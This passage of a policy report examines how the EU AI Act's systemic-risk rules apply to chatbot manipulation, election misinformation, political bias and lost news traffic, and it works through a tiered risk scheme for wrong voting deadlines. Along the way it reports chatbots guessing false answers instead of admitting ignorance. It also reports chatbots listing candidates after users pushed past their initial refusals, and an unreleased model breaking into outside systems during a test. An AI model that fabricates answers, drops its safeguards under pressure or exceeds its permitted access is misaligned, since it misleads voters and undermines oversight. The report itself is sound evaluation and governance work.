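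Results from one country may not hold in another. In Google DeepMind's experiments, participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain and the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. The AI Act covers risks in the EU, where voters use two dozen official languages and have very different party systems, and none of the experiments took place there. A provider that relies on British and American participants would need to explain in its report to the AI Office why the results apply to EU voters.

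The Code requires scenarios as well as tests, and its signatories discussed risk scenarios at a meeting in March 2026. Transluce, a non-profit AI research lab, has proposed sorting manipulation scenarios by the context in which people are exposed to the influence. A voter might consult an assistant at home, receive texts from a campaign, or argue with an automated account on social media. The context also affects what the provider can observe. It can study the conversations on its own assistant, but when a customer runs thousands of accounts on a social network, it may see only a stream of requests for short political messages. A single average score for persuasiveness would hide these differences.

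CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* reports that the signatories discussed managing systemic risks again on 17 July 2026. They have good reason to agree on common methods, because companies that choose their own issues, participants and comparison groups can produce figures that nobody can compare. The choice of issue alone can turn a three-point shift into a ten-point one.

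Testing for persuasion also creates a hazard, because conversations labelled with their effects could be used to train more persuasive models. Partly for this reason, the UK AI Security Institute, which funded the experiments with expert persuaders, does not let the researchers share most of the transcripts. Independent evaluators may therefore find manipulation results harder to check than most other results.

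### Company thresholds

In September 2025, shortly after the EU published the Code, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own safety rules, the Frontier Safety Framework. The framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could cause severe harm without further protection. Its third version introduced such a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The level covers models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors in identified high stakes contexts" (quoted in Axios, *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

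That is narrower than the Code in at least one way, because it concerns misuse by others. A lean that the company itself built into the model would not obviously reach the level. The words "substantially" and "high stakes" also leave Google DeepMind to decide how many points on an opinion scale are too many. In March 2026 Google DeepMind (2026) still described the level as exploratory. The current version of the framework, 3.1, dates from April 2026 and keeps the level, in the same group as chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks. The commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* judges this version an improvement overall but criticises its reliance on the company's internal judgement.

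OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's main set of rules for severe risks, originally tracked persuasion alongside dangers such as cyberattacks. In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the category and left political misuse to its terms of service and other policies. An outside AI safety researcher defended this approach to Fortune (2025), arguing that persuasion is hard to evaluate before release and is vaguer and more ambivalent than help with weapons or hacking.

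Both points are fair, and the tests at Google DeepMind illustrate the first. But terms of service work only against customers the company catches. They do not bind the company itself or require it to find out how persuasive a model is before millions of people use it.

OpenAI now includes harmful manipulation in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its safety framework under the Code. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for how it handles the most serious risks, and that the newer document responds to specific legal obligations. The Code thus appears to have led OpenAI to resume formally assessing a risk it had decided not to track voluntarily. Anthropic, Mistral AI and xAI also signed the safety chapter, so they too must define measurable tiers for manipulation.

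OpenAI may change its approach again. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework, after an unreleased model had broken into outside systems during a test. Because that incident prompted the revision, the new version is unlikely to focus mainly on persuasion.

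## Wrong answers, political bias and the loss of news sources

Wrong answers, political bias and the loss of news sources can do harm even when nobody intends to deceive, so they mostly fall outside the Code's definition of harmful manipulation. Whether a signatory must fully assess these harms depends on its own analysis, and therefore on how large the harms are and whether they grow as models become more capable.

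### How many people ask AI about news and politics

Chatbots are still a minor source of news, but their audience is growing. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10 percent of people in the institute's international survey use one for news each week, up from 7 percent in 2025. Only 1 percent call AI their main source. Weekly use is 17 percent in the youngest age group.

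*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026), from the Pew Research Center, similarly reports that 15 percent of American adults got news from chatbots at least sometimes in August 2026, up from 9 percent a year earlier, while 65 percent never did. *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (Van Green, 2026), also from Pew, reports that 8 percent were using chatbots for information about the November 2026 midterm elections three weeks before the vote.

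Many more people read AI-written answers without choosing a chatbot, because search engines put them above the links. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77 percent of American adults see such summaries at least sometimes. In the EU, ChatGPT's search function alone has 159.1 million users, according to OpenAI figures cited in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026). That figure covers searches on every subject, so the number of users who ask about politics is unknown.

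Political use of AI is concentrated in ChatGPT. Evertune's *What AI models are saying to voters ahead of the midterms* estimates that 70 to 85 percent of the people who asked an AI about the American parties or the midterms used ChatGPT. Evertune is a marketing company that used its own panel, so the exact range deserves some caution.

### Errors about voting

Before the midterms, the American nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good paid a research firm to collect 151,872 answers from seven AI products: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two AI features of Google Search. The researchers took questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so the test resembles what people type. Innovating for the Public Good and Gardner (2026) report in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that in an October sample,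 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote were outdated or wrong on a stated fact, and 5.9 percent could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

The average covers large differences between chatbots. One in three of Claude's voting answers was wrong or outdated, compared with one in four of Copilot's and one in ten of ChatGPT's. According to NPR, Anthropic responded that some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used the developer interface. The nonprofit said it had got comparable results on the web.

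A smaller test in June 2026 examined each answer in more detail. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, a study for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) consulted election officials about what voters ask and wrote complete, correct answers from official sources. They then asked six models, with web search on, 15 ordinary questions about each of ten states. In English, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete. GPT-5.5 scored 89 percent, Gemini 3.5 Flash 84 percent, and the other four models between 61 and 66 percent. Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for Election Day.

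The researchers count 12 percent of the English answers as potentially misleading because they were outdated or false. That figure may be too low, since another 16 percent were incomplete, and the study's coding rules describe an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. But the researchers also deliberately chose states with recent rule changes or disputes, where errors are more likely, and they asked each question only once.

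Every model did worse in Spanish, and the overall share of accurate and complete answers fell to 55 percent. In the nonprofit's test, 32 percent of Spanish voting questions ended in a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent for the same questions in English. This gap matters for a Union with so many languages because errors that fall mainly on one language group can shift a result if that group votes differently from the rest, whereas random errors across the electorate partly cancel out.

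*ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit* (Wilkins, 2026) summarises a Washington Post test in which chatbots wrote 3,000 voter guides. The chatbots could not find the congressional district for an exact address 48 percent of the time. When they did name one, it was wrong 22 percent of the time. The wrong answers are more worrying, since a voter who gets no district knows to look elsewhere. Much of the false information came from websites that other AI models had written.

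All these figures measure chatbots' answers. None of the tests followed voters to find out how many stayed at home or lost their ballot because of a chatbot. Eight percent of American adults is about 21 million people. As a rough calculation, if each of them had asked one question about how to vote, and 5.9 percent of the answers could mislead, about 1.2 million people would have received a misleading answer. The real number is probably lower, because most of these users wanted information about candidates or issues. Some of those who received a misleading answer would also have checked it or voted anyway.

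### Errors about the news

The broadest European evidence comes from a 2025 study in which the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, worked with the BBC and others to test how AI assistants answer questions about current affairs. Twenty-two broadcasters in 18 countries took part, working in 14 languages, and journalists found a significant problem in 45 percent of the answers. According to the EBU (2025), 31 percent of answers had faulty sourcing and 20 percent had major accuracy problems, such as invented details or outdated information. Gemini had significant problems in 76 percent of its answers, mostly with its sources.

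The EBU's deputy director general, Jean Philip De Tender, called these failings systemic, meaning they appear across borders and languages. That fits the older idea of correlated failure in finance but doesn't address the AI Act's other conditions. The broadcasters were also judging how assistants handle journalism like their own, so they have an interest in strict standards, particularly on attribution.

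A May 2026 test by Forum AI, a company led by Meta's former head of news partnerships, covers similar ground with a different method. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Bloomberg's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90 percent of answers to the election questions failed on accuracy, bias or choice of source, and nearly 36 percent contained at least one factual error. The 90 percent figure can include answers that failed only because Forum AI disapproved of a source. The 36 percent figure is closer to what most people would call a wrong answer, though a long answer with one wrong detail counts the same as one that is wrong throughout.

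### Whether better models make fewer errors

In early 2024, experts and election officials at a workshop organised by the AI Democracy Projects (2024) put questions about voting to five leading models. They rated more than half of the answers inaccurate, according to PBS. The 2026 tests found false or outdated statements in 12 to 14 percent of answers. The tests used different methods, but the gap is wide enough to suggest real progress. The EBU and BBC also found some improvement between the BBC's first test and their joint test.

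NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found the opposite trend. Chatbots repeated false claims in response to 35 percent of news prompts in August 2025, up from 18 percent a year earlier, according to NewsGuard figures reported in The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters*. The rate rose even though the models had become more capable, likely because chatbots had begun to search the web and to answer questions they used to decline.

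The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures these two tendencies separately. Its AA-Omniscience test records how many facts a model gets right and how often it gives a false answer instead of admitting ignorance when it cannot answer correctly. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra came second to Claude Fable 5.2 for factual accuracy, but at maximum effort guessed on 59 percent of the questions it could not answer correctly. In late October the rate was 50 percent for Claude Opus 5.5, 11 percent for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4 percent for Gemini 4 Argon.

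Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on 59 percent of the remaining 40, giving about 24 false answers. Another answers only 40 correctly but guesses on just 4 percent of the other 60, so it gives two or three false answers and misinforms far fewer people. Argon scores well below Astra and Opus 5.5 on the firm's overall index, so guessing doesn't simply decline as models improve.

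How often a model guesses depends heavily on how its developer trained it, and developers have mixed incentives. The latest index from Artificial Analysis (2026) gives accuracy twice the weight of avoiding false answers, and a lucky guess raises accuracy.

This evidence makes it hard to call error a risk specific to the most advanced models, if "specific" means significantly greater than in weaker models. Knowledge improves with capability, and the tendency to guess follows no clear pattern. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue tested the free default models that voters encounter, and the cheap Gemini 3.5 Flash did far better than Claude Sonnet 4.6. Search tools, source selection and training seem to matter at least as much as general ability.

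A provider's critics could still argue that people believe a better model's errors more readily. The available surveys don't test this directly. Reuters Institute found that 44 percent of chatbot users trust the news chatbots give, compared with 17 percent of non-users, but people who trust a tool are also more likely to start using it. In Haner's survey, 57 percent of those who get news from chatbots said they saw inaccurate information at least sometimes, which shows that many users do notice errors. To settle the point, researchers could have an old and a new model each write the same false answer about a deadline, then compare how many readers believe each version.

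### Large-scale hallucination as a test case

Hacker and colleagues use hallucination, the confident output of false information, to compare definitions of systemic risk. They cite research in which the share of hallucinated output fell from 40 percent for GPT-3.5 to 29 percent for GPT-4, and other work that found rates of 17 and 33 percent in specialised legal tools. They regard some hallucination as inevitable in current language models. They describe a paradox in which the best models make fewer errors than older ones but still enough to cause serious harm.

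Some doubt that the AI Act's systemic-risk rules apply to false output, because error rates are falling. The Act's rules for high-risk systems require companies to manage the risk of false output, but most ordinary chatbots fall outside the list of high-risk uses. A voter who asks a chatbot for a registration deadline could therefore lack protection under both sets of rules. Platform law covers some of these products, depending on how a company builds the model into a search engine or social network.

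Under the researchers' own definition, hallucination in general is a systemic risk. Plausible falsehoods can reach people across the Union. They influence decisions and public opinion and spread into every application built on the model. As trust in sources declines, people lose the shared facts that public debate and even court evidence depend on. Correcting one falsehood doesn't restore that trust.

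Data support the first steps of this argument, but mostly not the later ones. Millions of people receive AI answers, and a substantial minority of those answers are wrong. The claim that these errors reduce trust in accurate sources is an inference. Trust in news was already low, with 37 percent of people in the Reuters Institute survey trusting most news most of the time. No measurement separates the effect of chatbots from the many other reasons for distrust. The AI Democracy Projects argued similarly in 2024 that many small errors can add up to a gradual erosion of the truth, a claim that remains as hard to test.

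There is better evidence on whether the errors are correlated, but it is mixed. Hacker and colleagues warn about widespread reliance on a single model, and also that different models trained on similar data may fail together. All six models were less accurate in Spanish, which supports the second concern. But one product was wrong three times as often as another, which suggests that chatbots don't all make the same mistakes. Even a single model may answer the same question differently when asked again. Errors are most likely to spread widely when they come from a common source. If an election office leaves last year's rules on its website, for example, any chatbot that searches the web may pick them up.

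### Political bias and voting advice

In October 2025, shortly before a general election, the Dutch data protection authority measured political bias in four chatbots. It gave them the views of invented voters and asked which party suited each voter, so that it could compare the advice with the parties' actual positions. In 56 percent of cases, the chatbots put either the radical-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks-PvdA first. One chatbot did so more than 80 percent of the time. The chatbots hardly ever recommended the Christian Democrats, even to voters whose views matched that party's exactly.

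This bias draws voters on each side of politics towards one prominent party, possibly because the training data mention those parties most. It does not consistently favour the left or the right. Tests in the United States, which has two main parties, would be unlikely to detect it. In a country with proportional representation, smaller and centrist parties could lose seats because of this bias. The authority measured bad advice but not how many people followed it.

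Some voters ask for such advice. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat in Los Angeles who wanted to keep the Republican Spencer Pratt out of the mayoral runoff. Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, rather than city council member Nithya Raman. Bass and Raman both advanced. If Bass was safe and Raman was competing with Pratt for second place, a vote for Raman would have served the voter's aim better. Claude took its goal from the voter, so this looks more like doubtful tactical advice than partisan bias. A chatbot that gave the same advice to thousands of people could still affect the result of a close primary.

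A model's political lean may also change with the person who asks. *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025) tested 12 models throughout the campaign with thousands of questions and found that answers about the election shifted when the prompt described the user's demographic background. This weakens the idea that a model pushes everyone in the same direction, but it raises the concern that each group gets answers that match what it already believes. Most accuracy tests miss this because the testers use blank accounts with no earlier conversations.

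### Changes by providers and propaganda in the sources

In May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions on X. xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the system prompt that instructed Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. People noticed quickly because the replies were out of place. An instruction to treat one party's scandals slightly more gently would have been much harder to spot.

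Ordinary product decisions can also change what voters read. Around 2 February 2026, Google's AI search replaced some written summaries with lists of links, and the change appeared more pronounced for election questions, according to States United's *AI and Elections*. This probably reduced errors, since a list of links contains few claims, but it also removed the explanation. In October, shortly before the midterms, the chatbots in the nonprofit's test cited social media far less, especially Instagram. In June, Meta's Muse Spark had been the only model that regularly cited social media, especially Facebook and Instagram, which Meta also owns. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found no clear link between those citations and errors.

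None of these changes proves that a provider meant to favour a party, but they show that a test describes a product only on the day it was run. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, call for continuous checks instead. Because most political questions go to one product, a single decision by its provider can change the answers given to a large majority of the people who ask. This is stronger evidence of collective exposure than any of the error figures, although the effect on opinions has not been measured.

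Governments can influence a chatbot's answers by publishing material that its search tool finds. The propagandist intends to deceive, but neither the user nor the provider does. Earlier research by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found chatbots passing on content from Russian state media. The danger is greatest in what researchers call data voids, subjects with few reliable sources, because a small amount of propaganda can dominate the results.

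The chatbots did well against well-known falsehoods. De la Fuente and colleagues asked leading questions that assumed, for example, widespread voting by noncitizens, and no model endorsed the misleading claim more than 4 percent of the time. Muse Spark and Gemini hedged more than the others, in 22 and 18 percent of their replies. But journalists and officials have rebutted these claims many times, so a search tool can easily find the rebuttals. A rumour about a small town's mayor may never have been rebutted. The test also stopped after one question, while a person who believes a rumour is likely to argue with the answer.

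### The loss of news sources

Lieb (2025) reports in *Google users are less likely to click on links* that in March 2025, Google users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary search result in 8 percent of visits, compared with 15 percent when no summary appeared. They clicked on a link within the summary in about 1 percent of visits. The comparison probably overstates the effect of summaries somewhat, because they tend to appear for questions that a short answer can satisfy, and some of those users would not have clicked anyway.

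Users of standalone chatbots say they click through to sources more often. Across 27 countries, the Reuters Institute found that 9 percent of people used chatbots for news and 4 percent, nearly half of those users, said they always or often clicked through to the original source. People overestimate such habits, and the institute warns that its figures depend on what respondents remember and are willing to admit. Chatbot users were also less likely than search engine users to say they clicked to learn more, and more likely to say they clicked to verify the answer. Users will also have less reason to verify answers if chatbots become more reliable.

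Losing clicks does not necessarily lead news sites to employ fewer reporters, because they also get income from subscriptions, direct visits and public money. Their income was falling long before chatbots existed. Google restricts its AI summaries for breaking news and links to original reports instead, so background articles and explainers are more likely to lose clicks than the day's news. Only 1 percent of people rely mainly on AI for news, so chatbots cannot yet have replaced much news reading. But the people who read the most news use chatbots the most, and losing these readers would hurt publishers more than losing others.

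If newsrooms do close, even residents who have never used a chatbot will lose reporting that scrutinizes their local officials. This loss fits the idea of collective harm better than wrong answers do, because a wrong answer mainly hurts the person who receives it, unless there are enough of them to change an election result.

Losing news sources would also make the AI products worse. In the nonprofit's election test, local and regional outlets supplied 17 percent of all citations, compared with 10.8 percent for the national press. The chatbots therefore depend heavily on local and regional outlets, which are often the financially weakest part of the press. If these outlets shrink, search tools will find more outdated pages and more of the AI-written sites that caused errors in the Washington Post's voter guides, and propagandists will find more data voids to fill. Each step is plausible,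 but no study has yet traced the whole chain from lost clicks to newsroom closures to worse AI answers.

Licence fees from AI companies could replace some of the lost income. They do not by themselves improve the answers, and The Next Web argues that such deals have made inaccurate answers look more legitimate. Barbara Massing of the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (DW) argues in DW's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* that attribution is the central issue, because without it publishers lose the ability to produce fact-checked journalism. Attribution helps a publisher's reputation, but it brings in little money because few people click on the links in a summary.

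Better evidence may come from the companies' own data. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is using a right of access to platform data to investigate whether Google's AI summaries divert clicks from news sites, a question that bears on the DSA's protection of media pluralism. Researchers could also compare the traffic of French publishers with that of similar publishers in Germany or Spain, because by March 2026 Google had introduced the summaries in every country the Reuters Institute surveyed except France.

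## What treating unreliable information as a systemic risk would require

A provider that accepted unreliable information as a systemic risk would still have to decide what to test, how many errors to tolerate and what to change. Two campaign groups have published detailed demands, but neither proposes a test or an acceptable error rate. A provider could work out both for one fairly simple harm, false information about how to vote.

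### What the campaigners want

In 2024, Reporters Without Borders recommended that the law treat AI systems that give people news as high-risk, a class that already includes systems for sorting job applications. This category would include large search engines and social networks as well as chatbots that answer questions about the news. Their makers would have to give reliable sources more visibility, respect journalistic standards such as accuracy and impartiality, and undergo independent evaluation. The AI Office would write the standards with the news industry. To identify reliable sources, Reporters Without Borders suggests schemes such as the Journalism Trust Initiative, which it launched.

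It also proposes criminal penalties for people who deliberately publish harmful deepfakes, and a requirement that AI providers prevent such deepfakes from being created. Publishers would gain the right to know when AI companies use their work, to refuse that use, and to be paid for it, perhaps from a tax on AI companies' revenue.

When Reporters Without Borders left the drafting of the Code in April 2025, its director general, Thibaut Bruttin, complained that the text lacked "a single concrete provision" against the dangers to reliable information, according to Eunews' *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi tech industry* (2025). The group also objected to the technology industry's "overwhelming influence", as Agence Europe's *Reporters Without Borders pulls out of European ‘AI Code of Practice’ negotiations* reports. But the Code could not have contained most of what the group had asked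 for, because a new high-risk class would require an amendment to the AI Act, and a tax or a criminal penalty would require separate legislation.

In *Democracy and Electoral Processes* (September 2025), the European Partnership for Democracy, a network of organisations that promote democracy, proposes changes to the Code itself. It calls for a separate category of systemic risk named "civic discourse and electoral processes", a phrase from the Digital Services Act. The category would cover personalised messages that discourage people from voting, invented news about candidates or voting procedures, forged election records, biased output that pushes some groups out of public debate, and undisclosed use of AI by public authorities. The network also wants the Code's entry on cyber offence to mention attacks on voter databases, and the entry on manipulation to mention deepfakes and targeted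 political advertising.

The paper states that the Code refers to democracy-related risks only under harmful manipulation, but Appendix 1.1 also lists democratic processes among the examples that signatories must draw on. Adding the new category to that appendix would change little, because a provider could still consider the risk and rule it out. Assessment would become compulsory only if the category were added to the four specified risks in Appendix 1.4. The paper does not specify which list the category should be added to.

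### Rules for the model and rules for the product

Article 55 binds model providers, but most of these demands concern what happens in a finished product. The table sorts the main demands.

| Demand | Proposed by | Where it would apply |
|---|---|---|
| Favour reliable or verified sources | Both groups | Mostly the product, through its search tool |
| Meet journalistic standards, with independent checks | Reporters Without Borders | Product |
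| Prevent deepfakes or restrict them around elections | Both groups | Model and product |
| Restrict highly personalised political content | European Partnership for Democracy | Mostly the product |
| Watermark AI-made political content | European Partnership for Democracy | Model and product |
| Audit for bias and use inclusive training data | European Partnership for Democracy | Mostly the model |
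| Document data sources and known limitations | European Partnership for Democracy | Model |
| Tell publishers about use, let them refuse, pay them | Reporters Without Borders | Training data and the product's search tool |
| Offer detection tools to election authorities | European Partnership for Democracy | Separate software |
| Adopt internal rules for government use of AI | European Partnership for Democracy | Public authorities |

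The division matters because a model's reliability can vary greatly with the product it runs in. In the tests by de la Fuente and colleagues, only a third of the answers about voting that cited no source were complete, probably because the model had not searched the web. In Spanish, fewer than one in ten were complete. A product can also change while its model stays the same. After NPR showed Microsoft which questions about foreign propaganda Bing had answered wrongly, the search engine stopped displaying AI summaries for them.

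Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024) argues, as a central objection to the Code's first draft, that persuasion and manipulation depend too much on context for anyone to evaluate or reduce them by working on the model alone. It argues that choices about training data and deployment usually matter more than small gains in a model's performance.

Yet Hugging Face also thought the draft had missed the main source of systemic harm, unintended damage from companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale, such as wrong voting information. It wanted independent researchers to study such harms, coordinated by a body such as the AI Office's scientific panel, while developers supplied the information and applied the findings. Hugging Face has an interest in this division of work because many developers on its platform release a model without any product, but those developers do have a real difficulty, since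 they cannot see how people use their models.

Samwald and colleagues partly addressed the criticism in the final Code by requiring a provider's assessment to cover the products it can foresee. A company that runs its own chatbot can do this well, but it is much harder for a company whose model a local newspaper has connected to its own archive, or whose model anybody can download.

### A worked example: the deadline for postal ballots

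Suppose a provider with its own chatbot has decided that false voting information is a systemic risk. The figures below are invented, except those from a named test.

In a hypothetical case, a national parliament moves the deadline for receiving postal ballots from the close of polls on Sunday to the preceding Friday evening. A chatbot's underlying model finished training before the change. Its search tool finds the new law, but also dozens of town websites that list the old deadline. In the last week of the campaign, the chatbot tells many people that their ballots can arrive on Sunday. Their ballots arrive on Saturday and are not counted.

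Testing has already found a similar problem. For 2026, Arizona gives voters five calendar days after an election to confirm a signature that officials cannot match, but five of the six models that de la Fuente and colleagues tested gave the old limit of five business days. The models did about equally badly on Arizona's rules, so the researchers suspect that current information was hard to find, rather than that the models misread it.

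The provider bases its estimate on the million questions about voting rules it expects in election week. Innovating for the Public Good found that about 14 percent of answers were wrong or outdated, and that 5.9 percent had errors that could make someone lose their vote. At those rates, 140,000 of the provider's answers would be wrong or outdated, and 59,000 would be seriously misleading. The smaller figure is a better basis for a limit, because a false deadline does far more damage than a wrong telephone number.

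To evaluate its model, a provider could copy the method of de la Fuente and colleagues, who compared models' answers with official sources. About half of their questions were the same for every state, and the rest concerned local rules. An AI model checked the answers for omissions and mistakes before seven analysts graded them. Each model answered 150 questions in English. With that many questions, a measured error rate of 6 percent is compatible with a true rate between about 3 and 11 percent. That is precise enough to tell a good model from a bad one, but not to confirm that a model meets a strict limit.

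The provider therefore writes 200 questions with the election authority and asks each one ten times in every official language, with the search tool switched on. This gives 2,000 answers per language and shows whether a model that answers correctly once may answer wrongly the next time. Answers can also depend on how a question is worded. Utah asks postal voters for a four-digit identification number but will accept a matching signature instead. When de la Fuente and colleagues asked about this directly, 10 of 12 answers mentioned the signature. Of 36 answers to broader questions about postal voting, nine mentioned the number, and only four of those nine explained the alternative. The provider's test should include vague questions, since voters often do not know which rule to ask about.

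*Tiers.* The provider multiplies the share of seriously misleading answers by the number of questions it expects, and sorts the result into four levels.

| Tier | Seriously misleading answers expected in election week | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fewer than 1,000 | Normal monitoring |
| 2 | 1,000 to 10,000 | Official link in every answer and daily checks |
| 3 | 10,001 to 100,000 | No answers about voting rules, only a link to the authority |
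| 4 | More than 100,000 | No release in that country until the provider has fixed the fault |

At 59,000, a product that matched the American average would be in tier 3. Counting answers instead of using a percentage makes the size of the audience part of the risk, but it also means that a chatbot with only 5,000 such questions could mislead one user in ten and remain in tier 1.

These are not quite tiers in the sense of Measure 4.1, because they are based on the number of misleading answers rather than on capabilities. The provider can use them only because false information is not one of the four specified risks. If campaigners got it added to that list, the provider would have to use capability tiers instead, which fit the problem worse. Anyone who wants to make the assessment compulsory should therefore change Measure 4.1 as well.

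*Acceptance threshold.* The provider decides that tier 2 is acceptable, so at most 1 percent of the million answers may be seriously misleading. The Code requires a safety margin, so the provider sets the pass mark at 0.5 percent, or ten bad answers among the 2,000. If errors were independent, passing would make a true rate above 1 percent unlikely.

But errors are not independent. A model that answered 199 questions correctly and got the postal deadline wrong all ten times would have an error rate of exactly 0.5 percent and pass. If 5 percent of voters' questions that week concerned the deadline, 50,000 people would get a false answer. The provider therefore needs a second rule for common questions, such as allowing at most one misleading answer in ten attempts at each of the 20 most frequent.

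The most direct mitigation is to design the chatbot so that, for questions about voting, it always searches, draws on the election authority's website and links to it in the answer. The States United Democracy Center examined nearly 1,000 AI answers in late 2025 and early 2026 and found that they sent voters to their state's official election site less than half the time. A provider could check automatically whether answers include the link. However, a link does not guarantee that the answer agrees with the page. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) mentions research in which the cited sources failed to support about one in nine claims in Google's AI summaries.

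The provider can train the model itself to be more cautious. De la Fuente and colleagues often found models giving definite answers to questions whose answer depended on circumstances or had recently changed. A better-trained model would tell the user when two websites gave different deadlines. The researchers also recommend treating weak performance in languages other than English as a separate problem. Most of the gap between English and Spanish came from omitted details, so they doubt that it will close simply because models improve.

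The strictest measure is to refuse to answer, but refusals can fail. McQue (2026) reported for NPR, in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, that chatbots recommended candidates before the American midterms. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of the test, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), all five chatbots declined at first, but four produced lists for some of the invented voters after two or three prompts, which often included a claim that the user was in a hurry. Anthropic said it had recently updated the default instructions on its Claude.ai website to handle such requests better, but a change of that kind may not reach people who use the model through another company's product. Even a refusal that works has a drawback, because some people who get no answer will not look any further.

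*Monitoring.* The Code lets providers set dates for their lighter tests. This provider repeats its 200 questions eight weeks before the vote, whenever the rules change, and daily in the last week. It also gives the election authority a direct contact for reporting errors. De la Fuente and colleagues recommend this because many of the errors they found came from specific, correctable sources.

The provider will report an incident if, in the 30 days before an election, its chatbot gives at least 1,000 people a false statement about when, where or how to vote. It will set itself a 24-hour limit for informing the election authority and the AI Office, because the Code's 15-day limit could run past polling day. If it catches the false statement before anyone relies on it, it will record a near miss.

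The report has to describe the chain of events, the people affected, the company's response and anything the authorities should do, such as broadcasting a correction. The Code also calls for a description of the resulting harm, which no one is well placed to give. The provider knows how many people received the false deadline, and the election authority can count late ballots, but neither knows which ballots were late because of the false deadline.

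### What the number of errors leaves out

The figure of 140,000 is a rough estimate of wrong or outdated answers, not of lost votes. It comes from applying the 14 percent average across seven products to a million questions. The same questions would produce about 100,000 such answers at ChatGPT's rate and more than 330,000 at Claude's.

The figure of a million questions is also an assumption, and only the provider can replace it with a real count. Anthropic has shown that such counts are possible. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic reported that in one week of September 2026 about 0.01 percent of American conversations with Claude, or 100 in every million, included a request for advice on whom or what to vote for. A provider could count questions about deadlines and polling stations in the same way, though these are a different category and presumably become much more common just before a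 vote.

Not everyone acts on an answer, either. If one in ten of the 59,000 seriously misleading answers caused someone to lose their vote, 5,900 votes would be lost; if one in a hundred did, 590 would be. No study has measured this proportion, and it affects the result more than any plausible difference between two leading models.

A few thousand votes spread over a whole country will rarely change a result, but chatbot users are not representative of voters. Caucus AI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* reports that 21 percent of American voters under 35 expected to seek election information from chatbots, compared with 8 percent of those over 65. Errors would therefore mainly affect young voters. In the postal ballot example, they would also affect people who vote by post, and some parties have more supporters who vote this way than others.

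The figure of 59,000 misleading answers also lacks a baseline. Without chatbots, people would search the web, ask a relative or rely on memory, and some of them would get the date wrong. If those alternatives misled 4 percent of the million, chatbot use would result in 19,000 more people being misled. If they misled 8 percent, it would result in 21,000 fewer.

There is a little evidence on how chatbots compare with search, but it concerns propaganda rather than voting rules. In July 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions based on false stories from Russia, China and Iran to six chatbots and four search engines. The chatbots correctly rejected the story about three quarters of the time. They left it unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did, even though search results counted as a failure only if every relevant link on the first page repeated the falsehood. AI summaries above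 the search results did worse than the links below them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers marked as failures contained useful context.

So the same technology can give people better or worse information than they would otherwise have read, depending on the product. A provider could make this comparison with little extra work by also grading the first page of search results for each of its 200 voting questions. It would then know whether its chatbot adds to the number of misinformed voters, which is much closer to the harm the law addresses than an error rate alone.

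### The measurement objection

Critics can cite these gaps to argue that false information should not count as a systemic risk at all. They can say that without an agreed way to measure the risk, a provider cannot know whether it has complied and a regulator cannot treat companies consistently.

There is no agreed baseline error rate. Anchor Change's *Voters are using AI to fact check* reports that the British think tank Demos found misinformation in response to 34 percent of its questions about three Scottish constituencies, including wrong election dates and a false claim that voters needed identification. That is close to the Forum AI error rate that Bloomberg reported, but more than twice the rate in the American tests of voting information. The rates differ partly because Demos and Forum AI asked about more than procedure, and partly because the groups counted different things as errors.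 Hsu's *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* reports that MIT researchers considered it too early for firm conclusions about accuracy or bias and were still developing ways to analyse their data rigorously.

The tests give different error rates because they measure different things, so the AI Office or the signatories could address this objection by choosing one set of questions and one grading scheme. A fixed test can show that one product is three times as unreliable as another, or that a new version is worse than the last, even if it does not capture the true error rate among all voters.

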